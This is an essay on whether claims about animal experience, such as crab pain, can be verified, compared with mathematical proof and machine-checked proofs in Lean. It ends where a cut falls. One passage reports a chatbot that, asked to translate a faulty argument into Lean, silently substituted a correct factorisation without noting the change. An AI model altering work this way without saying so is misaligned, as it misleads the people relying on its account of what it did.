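# Can inferences about animal experience and other minds be verified? A comparison with mathematical proof

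## What it would mean to verify another creature's experience

The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know that another being has experiences, and which ones. Philosophers of the mid-twentieth century mainly asked it about other people. Since about 2000, biologists, animal welfare scientists and philosophers have been asking it about animals, from apes to bees, and legislators have begun to need answers. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check that a crab feels pain. Most of what scientists hold true also lacks such a proof, so it takes some care to say what is missing in the crab's case.

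Some fishers harvest brown crab claws by twisting them off. Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio (2021) report in *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* that crabs declawed this way picked at the wound, and held their remaining claw over it when an intact crab confronted them. In *Effects of Autotomy Compared to Manual Declawing on Contests between Males* (2016), McCambridge, Dick and Elwood found that declawed males were unusually submissive in contests over females, and won the female less often than males that had cast off a claw themselves, as crabs can. Most people who saw a human nurse a wounded hand like that would say it hurt. What would settle whether the wound hurts the crab?

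An animal's reaction to damage does not verify that it feels pain. Virtually all animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to injury, and these can trigger a withdrawal reflex without any signal reaching the brain. Biologists call this detection nociception and reserve the word "pain" for something more, though they disagree about what that is. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an aversive sensory and emotional experience, and Passantino and colleagues concede that researchers have no access to that inner state. Robert Elwood, one of those colleagues, had earlier proposed a testable definition: a non-reflexive response to a harmful stimulus that alters future behaviour. Experiments can establish whether a crab is in pain by this definition, but the definition does not mention feeling, so the result leaves open whether the crab feels anything.

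The same gap remains in a careful experiment. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected water or dilute acetic acid into one hind leg of each of 96 crabs. None of the 24 crabs given water rubbed the leg afterwards, but 25 of the 72 given acid did. The comparison shows that the acid, not the needle, caused the rubbing. Inferring pain from the rubbing is a further step, and Barr and Elwood are cautious about it. They describe the rubbing as "consistent with the idea of pain" and as adding to the evidence for it.

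### Experience, sentience and the first-person asymmetry

Here, a creature has experience if there is something it is like for that creature to be in its current state. The phrase "something it is like" is Thomas Nagel's, and philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* distinguishes it from less disputed senses of "conscious". Hardly anyone denies that a crab is conscious in some ways if it is awake, notices a rock and walks round it, but people disagree about whether any of this is like something for the crab.

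Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. An animal that had a faint visual impression of its surroundings but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would have experience without sentience. The review *Animal sentience* notes that some writers use "sentience" for experience of any kind. The narrow sense matters most morally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch follows Jeremy Bentham in holding that a being that can feel pain or pleasure deserves moral concern, whether or not it can reason or talk.

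Another's experience is hard to find out about because people don't learn of their own experiences in the way others do. Someone with a toothache knows about it without observing their own behaviour, but everyone else has to go by the hand pressed to the jaw, the wince and the complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, citing the philosopher Alec Hyslop, gives this asymmetry as one main source of the whole problem, though it adds that people do sometimes learn about their own states from others. For example, a friend may see that you are angry before you do. The asymmetry is also harder to overcome than other gaps in knowledge, because it is no accident that one person is not another. By contrast, A. J. Ayer attributed a historian's inability to watch the Battle of Hastings to an accident of position in time, since a witness could have stood there.

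### Which animals, and what it is like

It is easy to confuse the question of whether the crab has any experience with the question of what its experience is like, if it has any. The wound might burn, throb, or feel like something for which no human has a word. The encyclopedia's entry on animal consciousness calls the first the Distribution Question and the second the Phenomenological Question. A person can be confident that an animal has experience while knowing almost nothing about what that experience is like. Nagel thought people were in this position with bats.

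If experience is private, nobody may be able to fully grasp what echolocation is like for a bat, but it does not follow that nobody can tell whether the bat has experience. The encyclopedia entry argues that this conclusion requires another premise, that experience explains no animal behavior other than speech. Someone who thinks pain helps explain why a crab covers its wound has a reason to infer pain from that behavior, even if little can be known about how the pain feels.

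Doubts about other minds also differ in depth. Someone may be unsure whether another person is angry or only tired, and may get it wrong. The philosopher Anita Avramides calls this the "thin" sceptical problem and contrasts it with a "thick" one, the radical doubt that anyone else feels at all. Radical doubt needs a scenario that no hospital or court assumes to be true, in the style of Descartes, where an evil demon has filled the world with automata that move and talk like people but feel nothing.

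Doubt about fish or bees resembles radical doubt in being about whether there is any experience there, but it rests on particular reasons, as everyday doubts do, and new findings could strengthen or weaken it. One reason is the lack of verbal reports. People can say what they feel, and their words mostly agree with their faces and actions, but fish and bees can't give us this evidence. Attempts to teach animals human-like languages, mostly with great apes, have never produced an animal that could settle the matter in conversation. Another reason is that behaviour may be poor evidence of experience. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that a defensive circuit, separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience, controls much of what people call a fear response, in humans as well as in other mammals. If he is right about people, a crab might also defend its wound without experiencing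 anything.

This doubt has practical consequences. A bill in New York City would stop restaurants from boiling lobsters and crabs alive and would fine repeat offenders, according to IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs* (2026). In 2005, a panel of the European Food Safety Authority recommended that the rules protecting laboratory animals cover decapods, the group that includes crabs and lobsters. The 2010 directive protected octopuses and their relatives but left decapods out because critics had disputed that the panel's studies were conclusive, Passantino and colleagues report. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, founding editor of the journal *Animal Sentience*, has complained that philosophers treat the other-minds problem as theirs. He argued in *Animal Suffering* (2018) that it belongs to the other minds, since they are the ones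 who suffer if people wrongly conclude that they feel nothing.

### Three senses of "verify"

What would "conclusive" have meant? The verb "verify" has at least three meanings, and they set very different standards.

In the strictest sense, verifying a claim means proving it, by deriving it from axioms using stated rules. We can easily write a derivation about a crab: every animal that guards a wound feels pain; this crab guards its wound; therefore this crab feels pain. The inference is valid, and a computer could check it. But the first premise is a general claim about animals, not an axiom. Only observation could support it, and anyone who doubts that the crab feels pain will doubt this premise for the same reasons.

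Verifying a claim can also mean checking it directly against the thing it describes. Anyone can look at a crab and verify that it has lost a claw. To verify the crab's pain in the same way, a person would apparently have to feel that pain. Ayer thought that even telepathy would not be enough, because any experience the telepath had would be the telepath's own.

In a weaker sense, to verify a claim is to have evidence for it so strong, and from so many sources, that it would be unreasonable not to believe it. Astronomers have verified in this sense that the earth orbits the sun, though they have no mathematical proof of it. If anyone ever verifies that a crab feels pain, it will most likely be in this sense, and the practical question is how strong the evidence is or could become. The European dispute over "conclusive" studies makes sense only as a dispute about this kind of evidence, because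 no study of any animal could have met the standard of mathematical proof.

Strong evidence can still leave a claim uncertain or imprecise, and the word "approximate" tends to blur the difference. Smets (1999), writing on imperfect data, gives the example of someone who is sure that John has at least two children. This knowledge is certain but imprecise. Someone who thinks that John has exactly three children, but is not sure, has a precise but uncertain belief. Mathematics has many results that are certain but imprecise, such as the theorem that π lies between 3.1 and 3.2.

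Detail and probability trade off against each other. If claim A implies claim B, then A cannot be more probable than B, or P(A) ≤ P(B). "The crab feels a dull ache where its claw was" implies "the crab feels something unpleasant", which implies "the crab feels something". Each claim is less detailed than the one before and at least as probable. A researcher might therefore reasonably be fairly confident of the vaguest claim while having no idea whether the most detailed one is true. Human reports are imprecise too. In the lecture *The other-minds problem in other species*, Harnad (2018) allows that words never describe an experience exactly, though they come "close enough". Someone can be sure of having a pain even if they cannot put it into words.

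### Harnad's two certainties

Harnad has argued for some thirty years that we can be certain of two things, the truths of mathematics and logic and the fact of our own experience. The clearest statement is in *Re: The Other-Minds Problem* (Harnad, 1997), an online discussion at the University of Southampton in which Harnad took a correspondent through Descartes's method of doubt. Descartes asked whether he could doubt each of his beliefs. By Harnad's account, the truths of mathematics and logic survived because denying any of them leads to a contradiction, and so did the fact of one's own experience, since to doubt is already to experience something.

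Harnad (2024) points out in *Socratic Dialogue with ChatGPT4+ on Cartesian Certainty* that a person with a toothache may be wrong about the tooth, because the trouble may be in the jaw. With enough ingenuity, that person can also doubt having teeth, or a body, or even having felt anything a moment ago. The only certainty is the feeling itself, which nobody can doubt while feeling it. Harnad therefore thinks that Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" claims too much, because it brings in a self and its existence, both of which can be disputed. Harnad proposes *Sentio, ergo sentitur* instead, which means roughly "I feel, therefore there is feeling".

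Nothing else is certain. The laws of physics, the outside world, tomorrow's sunrise and the minds of other people are at best "overwhelmingly likely". For Harnad, a claim can still be true without being certain, and the possibility of doubt does not oblige anyone to disbelieve it or even to suspend judgement. People can be as sure that others have minds as that the earth orbits the sun. Harnad also thinks we can know things that are not certain. He says flatly in his lecture that we know other people feel, shortly after granting that nobody can prove it, "either mathematically or experimentally".

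In Harnad (1995), *Re: Descartes and the Mind*, Harnad insists to another correspondent that certainty is sharply different from very high likelihood, just as immortality is different from an extremely long life. If he is right, no number of experiments will amount to a proof, whether they study crabs or gravity.

In *Certainty* (2025), Harnad keeps the two certainties but claims less for them. He says they are not a foundation for science, which was only ever about probability on the evidence so far, "provisional and approximate". He adds that certainty is itself a feeling, and that one can feel certain of something false. For example, a mathematician may feel certain of a proof that contains a mistake. This is consistent with Harnad's scheme if the feeling of certainty is kept separate from the impossibility of error, since a mathematician can be wrong about whether a claim is a theorem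 even though no theorem can be false.

Even in one's own case, one can be much more certain that one is having an experience than of what it is like. It is hard to deny that one feels what one feels while feeling it, but this does not describe the feeling. Once the sufferer calls the pain "burning", or says that it is worse than yesterday's, the claim depends on memory or comparison, and Harnad himself counts memory among the things open to doubt. Wittgenstein made the related point that where whatever seems right to me is right, there is no use in talking about "right". On that view, the toothache is less a case of perfectly secure knowledge than one where the question of being right or wrong does not arise. Harnad could accept much of this, since he claims certainty only that feeling occurs.

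The psychologist Tim Racine (2016) raised a different objection in a reply to Harnad's editorial launching *Animal Sentience*. In *Harnad on Other Minds*, Harnad had written that we can feel only our own feelings and that, unless others tell us what they feel, we can only infer it from their behaviour. Racine thinks this distinguishes too sharply between the mental and the behavioural, which he considers intrinsically related. If guarding a wound is part of being in pain, and not merely an outward sign of it, then an observer of the crab sees more than Harnad allows. That would narrow the gap between behaviour and feeling, but it would not by itself show that the crab's guarding is part of being in pain, because some protective movements, such as reflex withdrawals, can occur without pain.

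Harnad's division also does not show how probable a crab's pain is. Nobody can prove that a crab feels pain, but the same is true of tomorrow's sunrise, the feelings of one's neighbours and any guess about clams. Harnad reports that doubt has largely gone for mammals and birds but persists for fish, and still more for insects and shellfish. He thinks that the suffering of a lobster in a boiling pot is obvious to anyone who has watched it, but someone who disagrees about the lobster can still accept everything he says about the two certainties.

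## What a mathematical proof establishes

A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Mathematicians rarely write out every line, and expect a trained reader to supply the missing ones. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, from about 300 BC, is short enough for a reader to see what each step depends on.

### Euclid's proof

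A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Euclid showed that every finite list of primes misses at least one.

Call the primes on the list p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, multiply them together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

So far the argument uses only the fact that multiplying and adding whole numbers gives another whole number.

Next, some prime q divides N, because every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. That earlier theorem needs its own proof. The smallest divisor of N greater than 1 must be prime. If it were not, a smaller number greater than 1 would divide it and therefore also divide N, so it would not be the smallest. This proof assumes that any non-empty collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, a principle that modern arithmetic derives from its axiom of induction.

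Suppose q is on the list. Then q divides both the product of the list and N, which is larger than the product by 1. A number that divides two others also divides their difference, because qa − qb = q(a − b), so q divides 1. But primes are by definition greater than 1, and no number greater than 1 divides 1, so q is not on the list. The argument doesn't depend on which primes the list contains, so it works for every finite list.

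For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives N = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Neither of those primes is on the list. The example makes the argument easier to follow but adds no support for the theorem.

### How a machine checks a proof

In a fully formal proof, every line is a string of symbols, and the rules refer only to the shapes of the strings. One common rule, modus ponens, allows the line "B" wherever "A" and "if A then B" both appear earlier. Someone checking the hundredth line against this rule has fewer than 10,000 pairs of earlier lines to examine. The whole check therefore ends after a finite number of comparisons, and the checker doesn't need to know what the symbols mean. Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when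 n is a whole number greater than 2.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs for a computer to check. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression, and it accepts the proof if the expression has that type. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, performs this check. The software around the kernel is much larger and helps users build proofs, but nobody has to trust it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof this software produces. The check is therefore the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof.

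### Nine hundred million favourable cases

Many confirmed instances can make a general claim convincing without proving it. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 1 has none. For n = 10, exactly half of the numbers qualify (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). The conjecture holds for every n from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257.

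Anyone testing Pólya's conjecture on the whole numbers in order, starting from 2, would find that it holds for the first 906,150,255. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that an exception exists, and Minoru Tanaka identified the first one in 1980. However many cases a person checks, infinitely many remain, and the checked cases are never a fair sample because they are all small. Euclid's argument avoids this weakness because it covers every finite list of primes at once.

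In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that if Pólya's conjecture were true, certain numbers connected with the distribution of the primes would have to obey exact relations that there was no reason to expect. A mathematician who weighed this result along with the favourable cases would have had grounds to doubt the conjecture well before anyone found a counterexample.

### Certain relative to the axioms

A proof shows that a theorem follows from some axioms, so the theorem is only as secure as those axioms. Scientific American's *Proofs and Guarantees* points out that proofs have to start somewhere. Mathematicians can derive the usual axioms of arithmetic, the Peano axioms, from set theory, but then the axioms of set theory need justifying too. The essay takes seriously two possible justifications for the axioms of arithmetic. They may be self-evident, or people may accept them because they have the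 right consequences, much as physicists accept the principles of quantum mechanics.

A. C. Paseau, in *Deductive Theories and Non-Deductive Knowledge*, thinks that the axioms of arithmetic come close to the ideal of self-evidence but that those of set theory do not. Even people who find set theory's axiom of replacement somewhat intuitive would not call it self-evident, and part of the case for set theory is that so much useful mathematics follows from it. Paseau also invents a theory called Bobology, whose "axioms" are facts about a friend's height, nose and shoulders. Its theorems follow rigorously, but they are only as reliable as the measurements behind the axioms. Likewise, the derivation of a crab's pain is only as reliable as its premises, including the general one about wound-guarding.

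A more cautious view is that mathematicians know only conditional claims, of the form "if these axioms are true, then so is this theorem". The Scientific American essay calls this nearly absurd, since hardly anyone is agnostic about whether 2 + 3 = 5. That objection seems right for simple arithmetic. It is less obviously right for theorems that need the more powerful axioms of set theory, where some mathematicians may want to assert only the conditional claim.

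It would help to prove at least that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never contradict one another. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms.

Gödel gave a code number to every formula and every proof. The claim "no proof in T ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a claim about whole numbers, which T can express. He also constructed a sentence G that amounts, under this coding, to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G by modus ponens, which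 a consistent T cannot do.

None of this makes arithmetic doubtful. Set theory can prove that the Peano axioms are consistent, and Paseau counts their consistency among the things mathematicians know. But anyone who doubts that set theory is itself consistent has to look beyond set theory for a proof. A theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

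In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a new kernel that the AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean could not have proved its own logic consistent without an outside assumption.

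### Mistakes in checking

David Hume raised a different worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are "certain and infallible", but people make mistakes in applying them, so in practice all knowledge turns into probability. He observed that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve it, and is greatest when the learned world does, whereas certainty would not come in degrees.

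The problem is worse for longer proofs. If each of 10,000 steps has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that the proof contains at least one is nearly 10%. Hume went on to argue that people must also doubt their estimates of their own reliability, then doubt those doubts, until no belief is left. His first point does not depend on this further argument, which fails because reviewing an estimate can raise it as well as lower it.

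Mathematicians have often found gaps in proofs that seemed complete. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. After two months of intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Wiles needed about a year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much larger case. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, from which every finite group is built. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Fukui recounts that mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, although one part stayed open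 until 2004, and that no referee ever read the whole proof.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe taking a different route to it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So group theorists had been right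 to believe the classification, but they believed it on the kind of grounds Hume described, trusting a great many careful people, some of whom had made mistakes.

Computer checking removes most of this human error, but the checkers themselves can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated fault in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the bug report.

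Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to be sceptical about independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a further search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Using several checkers therefore seems to help, since a false proof has to exploit a different fault in each. But the claim that a particular program ran correctly on a particular machine is still empirical. A theorem that follows from its axioms does so necessarily, but there is always some doubt, however small, about whether anyone has checked this properly.

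### Whether the statement means what it should

A kernel can only check the statement it receives. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a line of Lean that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but would reject any attempted proof.

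An error in formalizing a statement comes to light when the proof fails, but it is more dangerous if the wrong statement is provable. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library that defines "IsPrime" to mean "prime and greater than 3". Lean could then correctly prove that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Readers who assumed that "IsPrime" simply meant "prime" would wrongly conclude that this was also true of 2 and 3.

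The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty written argument into Lean. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof of the theorem, which is true, but the written argument was still wrong.

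Better software may not close the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) builds on an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988. A machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question only after someone has put the question into formal terms. That second version may also fail to capture the question, so the same problem returns. Eventually a person has to judge whether a formal statement means what people intended.

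Sometimes that judgement is easy. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which teams of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. According to the company's technical report, the only Lean code humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A comparison program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Guu observes that the statement involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, so a reader can inspect it quickly.

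The statement of the classification is much harder to inspect. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that Axiom's statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and then nobody could prove the list complete. This is a good argument, but it relies on a judgment about what would probably have happened if a definition were wrong, and no kernel has checked that judgment.

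### Belief without proof

Paseau thinks that evidence short of proof can give us knowledge of a mathematical claim, contrary to the traditional view that nobody knows such a claim until someone has proved it. His main example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes. The Scientific American essay reports that the conjecture holds for every such number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Mathematicians have also proved several slightly weaker claims, and have shown that any exceptions would become vanishingly rare as the numbers grow.

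There is also reason to think that any exception would have turned up early. The number 10 can be written as the sum of two primes in two ways, 3 + 7 and 5 + 5, and 100 in six. Models that treat the primes as randomly scattered predict that the number of ways generally keeps growing. If so, exceptions are most likely among the small numbers, which people have already checked. Paseau argues that if the claim were about the physical world, nobody would hesitate to say that evidence like this gave knowledge. Paseau adds that people know some axioms by non-deductive means, so even knowledge gained by proof may partly depend on non-deductive evidence.

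The obvious objection is that Pólya's conjecture also passed every test over a very long range before a counterexample was found. This is a strong objection to relying on instances alone, but a weaker one to Paseau, because the case for Goldbach's conjecture includes reasons to expect the checked numbers to be the hard ones, while Ingham's result suggested the opposite for Pólya's. Still, the primes are not random, and a random model that has matched them well so far does not rule out an exception.

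Another objection is that mathematicians almost always use "known" to mean "proved". Paseau answers that mathematicians are experts on numbers and shapes, and have no special authority on what knowledge is. A referee suggested to Paseau that mathematicians may mean "known on the basis of proof", which would make part of the dispute about the meaning of a word.

Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, before it was proved, and Paseau listed it among the claims that people might already know. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it. It would be odd to say that the earlier belief had been unjustified until that day. The proof ruled out any exception among infinitely many cases, which the earlier evidence could not do.

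### Grounds that anyone can inspect

According to Fukui, Alpöge posted a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independent checkers had accepted it. The checkers people turned to included Breitner's new kernel (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or find the argument intuitive, to check the proof.

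Checking a proof this large can take a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could not vouch for any of it until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He needed nothing else, because the files already contained the axioms, the definitions and every step.

Complete files also let readers catch cheating. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a case where Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own definitions. A standard command that lists the axioms behind a theorem showed one more than the usual three, an assumption that the compiler's answer was right. Anyone who ran the command could see this assumption and reject the proof. In a genuine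 proof, too, a doubter can examine everything that supports the theorem, just as the person who found the proof can.

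## What counts as verifying a claim about the world

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet had to be if it was disturbing the orbit of Uranus and Newton's law of gravitation was true. Astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope at the place and found Neptune. Hahn points out in *Logic, Mathematics and Knowledge of Nature* that astronomers learned the planet existed by looking, not by calculating, and that the telescope might have shown an empty patch of sky. He concludes that nobody knows any law of nature to be valid. People assert such laws tentatively and keep them as long as their consequences agree with observation.

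If Hahn was right, Neptune's existence can't be proved any more than the crab's pain can. Hahn belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted to know how a claim must be connected to observation to be about the world at all.

### The verification principle

Moritz Schlick, the leader of the group, held that a statement has meaning only if someone could in principle observe a difference between its being true and its being false. One example in his *Positivism and Realism* (1932) is the claim that there is a 3,000-metre mountain on the far side of the moon. Nobody could check this then, but everyone knew what checking would involve, so the claim made sense. Schlick thought the claim that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any effect on anything was empty rather than false, because everything would be the same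 without the nucleus.

Schlick reasoned the same way about experience. Suppose two people look at green paper, both call it green, and they agree on every comparison with other colours. Most philosophers thought it possible but improbable that one of them was having the experience the other has when looking at something red. Schlick replied that nobody could discover such a difference, so "they have the same experience" can only mean that their reactions agree. By this reasoning, once people knew everything a crab does and would do, it would make no sense to ask whether it also feels anything.

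Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, separates two doctrines that members of the Vienna Circle often conflated. One is a test of whether a statement is meaningful, which requires only that some observation could bear on it. The other is a theory of meaning, on which what a statement means is the method of verifying it. "The crab is in pain" passes the test if pain affects what crabs do. Only the theory implies that the sentence is only about what people could observe.

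### "Mr. A is now excited"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap applied the stronger doctrine to psychology. In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), he claimed that every psychological sentence has the same content as some sentence about a body. He compared "Mr. A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm". An observer can infer that the support is firm from its shape and colour, because supports that look like it are usually firm. An observer can likewise infer that A is excited from his face, gestures or handwriting. Either inference may be wrong, and further tests may correct it.

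To call a wooden support firm is to say that its structure lets it bear a light load without noticeable bending. In Carnap's view, to call a person excited is likewise to say that their body, especially the nervous system, has a structure associated with a fast pulse and rapid breathing, and that certain stimuli would produce agitated movements and vehement answers. Physicists don't treat firmness as a hidden force that accompanies the structure of the wood, and Carnap thought that psychologists who treated excitement as something behind the bodily state were making the equivalent mistake.

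Carnap rejected the argument that, because I feel something when I behave angrily, other people who behave that way probably feel it too. He compared it with an inference about matchboxes. Someone who finds matches in one box can reasonably infer that a similar box contains matches, because they can open the second box and look. Nobody can look for a feeling in another person, A, over and above A's bodily state, so Carnap called the conclusion that A has such a feeling meaningless. He thought asking A would not help, because A's answer is evidence only if the listener already understands what it would mean for A to be angry.

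Carnap saw no difference in principle between interpreting a person's speech, an animal's movements and the needle of a voltmeter, though some support more inferences than others.

Many philosophers have objected that this changes the meaning of the sentences. A patient who says "it hurts" has usually not checked her pulse or predicted her own reactions. A doctor who says "she is in pain" means to attribute to her the same thing she is complaining about. Hilary Putnam later imagined "super-spartans", people who feel severe pain but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it. Such people may never exist, but the story makes sense, and it would not if being in pain simply meant being disposed to show the signs.

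Carnap partly changed his position in a remark added to his essay in the anthology *Logical Positivism*. He says there that scientific psychology does better to treat "excited" as a theoretical term, which gets its meaning from a whole theory and has only indirect links to observation. A super-spartan could then be in pain without being disposed to show it. But Carnap still held that psychological statements are about a person's physical state. Someone who wonders whether a crab feels its wound is asking whether a certain physical state comes with a feeling, and deciding what words mean doesn't answer that question.

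### From verification to confirmation

The strict demand for verification also rules out general claims outside psychology. In 1929 Ludwig Wittgenstein told Schlick and a colleague that a statement nobody could ever verify completely would mean nothing. "Arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, so it fails this test. Schlick accepted this and, Uebel reports, treated scientific laws as instructions for forming statements rather than as statements.

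In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer relaxed the demand for conclusive verification. He called a claim verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Laws of nature are verifiable only in the weak sense, and so are claims about the remote past, however good the historical evidence. Ayer added that every claim except a tautology is at most a probable hypothesis, and he counted the truths of logic and mathematics as tautologies.

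Ayer therefore required only that some possible observation be relevant to whether a claim is true. "The crab is in pain" meets this requirement if any observation would count for or against it, but people wouldn't ordinarily say that scientists had verified the claim without much stronger evidence.

Even this low standard proved hard to define. Ayer proposed that a factual claim, when combined with other premises, must yield a prediction that those premises don't yield alone. Isaiah Berlin objected that this lets in nonsense, as David Lewis recounts in *Ayer's first empiricist criterion of meaning*. Any sentence N, even a nonsensical one, passes the test if we add the premise "if N, then this paper is white". Together they yield "this paper is white", which the added premise does not yield alone. Philosophers are still trying to improve the definition. Leitgeb, in *Vindicating the verifiability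 criterion*, defends a revised version based on current assumptions about confirmation and meaning.

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, replaced verification with confirmation. One of his examples is the claim that there is a white sheet of paper on the table. We can check this by looking at the paper, touching it and, if in doubt, testing it chemically. But the claim implies an unlimited number of predictions about further observations, and any of them might fail. So even this claim can only become better confirmed, and Carnap concluded that it differs from a law of nature in this respect only in degree. People must decide when the evidence is good enough to accept a claim, and no general rule determines when it is, though for the sheet of paper there is hardly anything to decide.

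Carnap notes in *Truth and Confirmation* that a statement may be better confirmed today than it was yesterday, but that it makes no sense to say it is true today and was not true yesterday. For example, if crabs feel pain, they felt it before anyone had collected evidence of it.

Carnap also gave up the claim that psychological sentences, or any others in science, can be translated into sentences about observations. Suppose we translate "there is a round black table in my room" as "anyone who looks will see one, anyone who reaches out will feel one", and so on. If there is no table and nobody is in the room to look or reach out, all these conditionals are still true in the logic Carnap was using. A definition of pain would fail in the same way. If "this crab is in pain" meant "if someone injects acid into its leg, it rubs the leg", every crab that nobody ever injected would be in pain.

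He proposed a looser link, which he called a reduction sentence: if someone injects the crab, then it is in pain if and only if it rubs the leg. This sentence doesn't determine whether a crab that nobody injects is in pain, and other sentences can link pain to other evidence. Proposing the sentence also doesn't establish that it is true of crabs.

The Vienna Circle had once called "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" meaningless. Carnap later preferred to allow the sentence into the language of science and call it false. That seems right for animals too, since a sceptic can then say that clams feel nothing without having to call the question meaningless.

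### Trying to refute a claim

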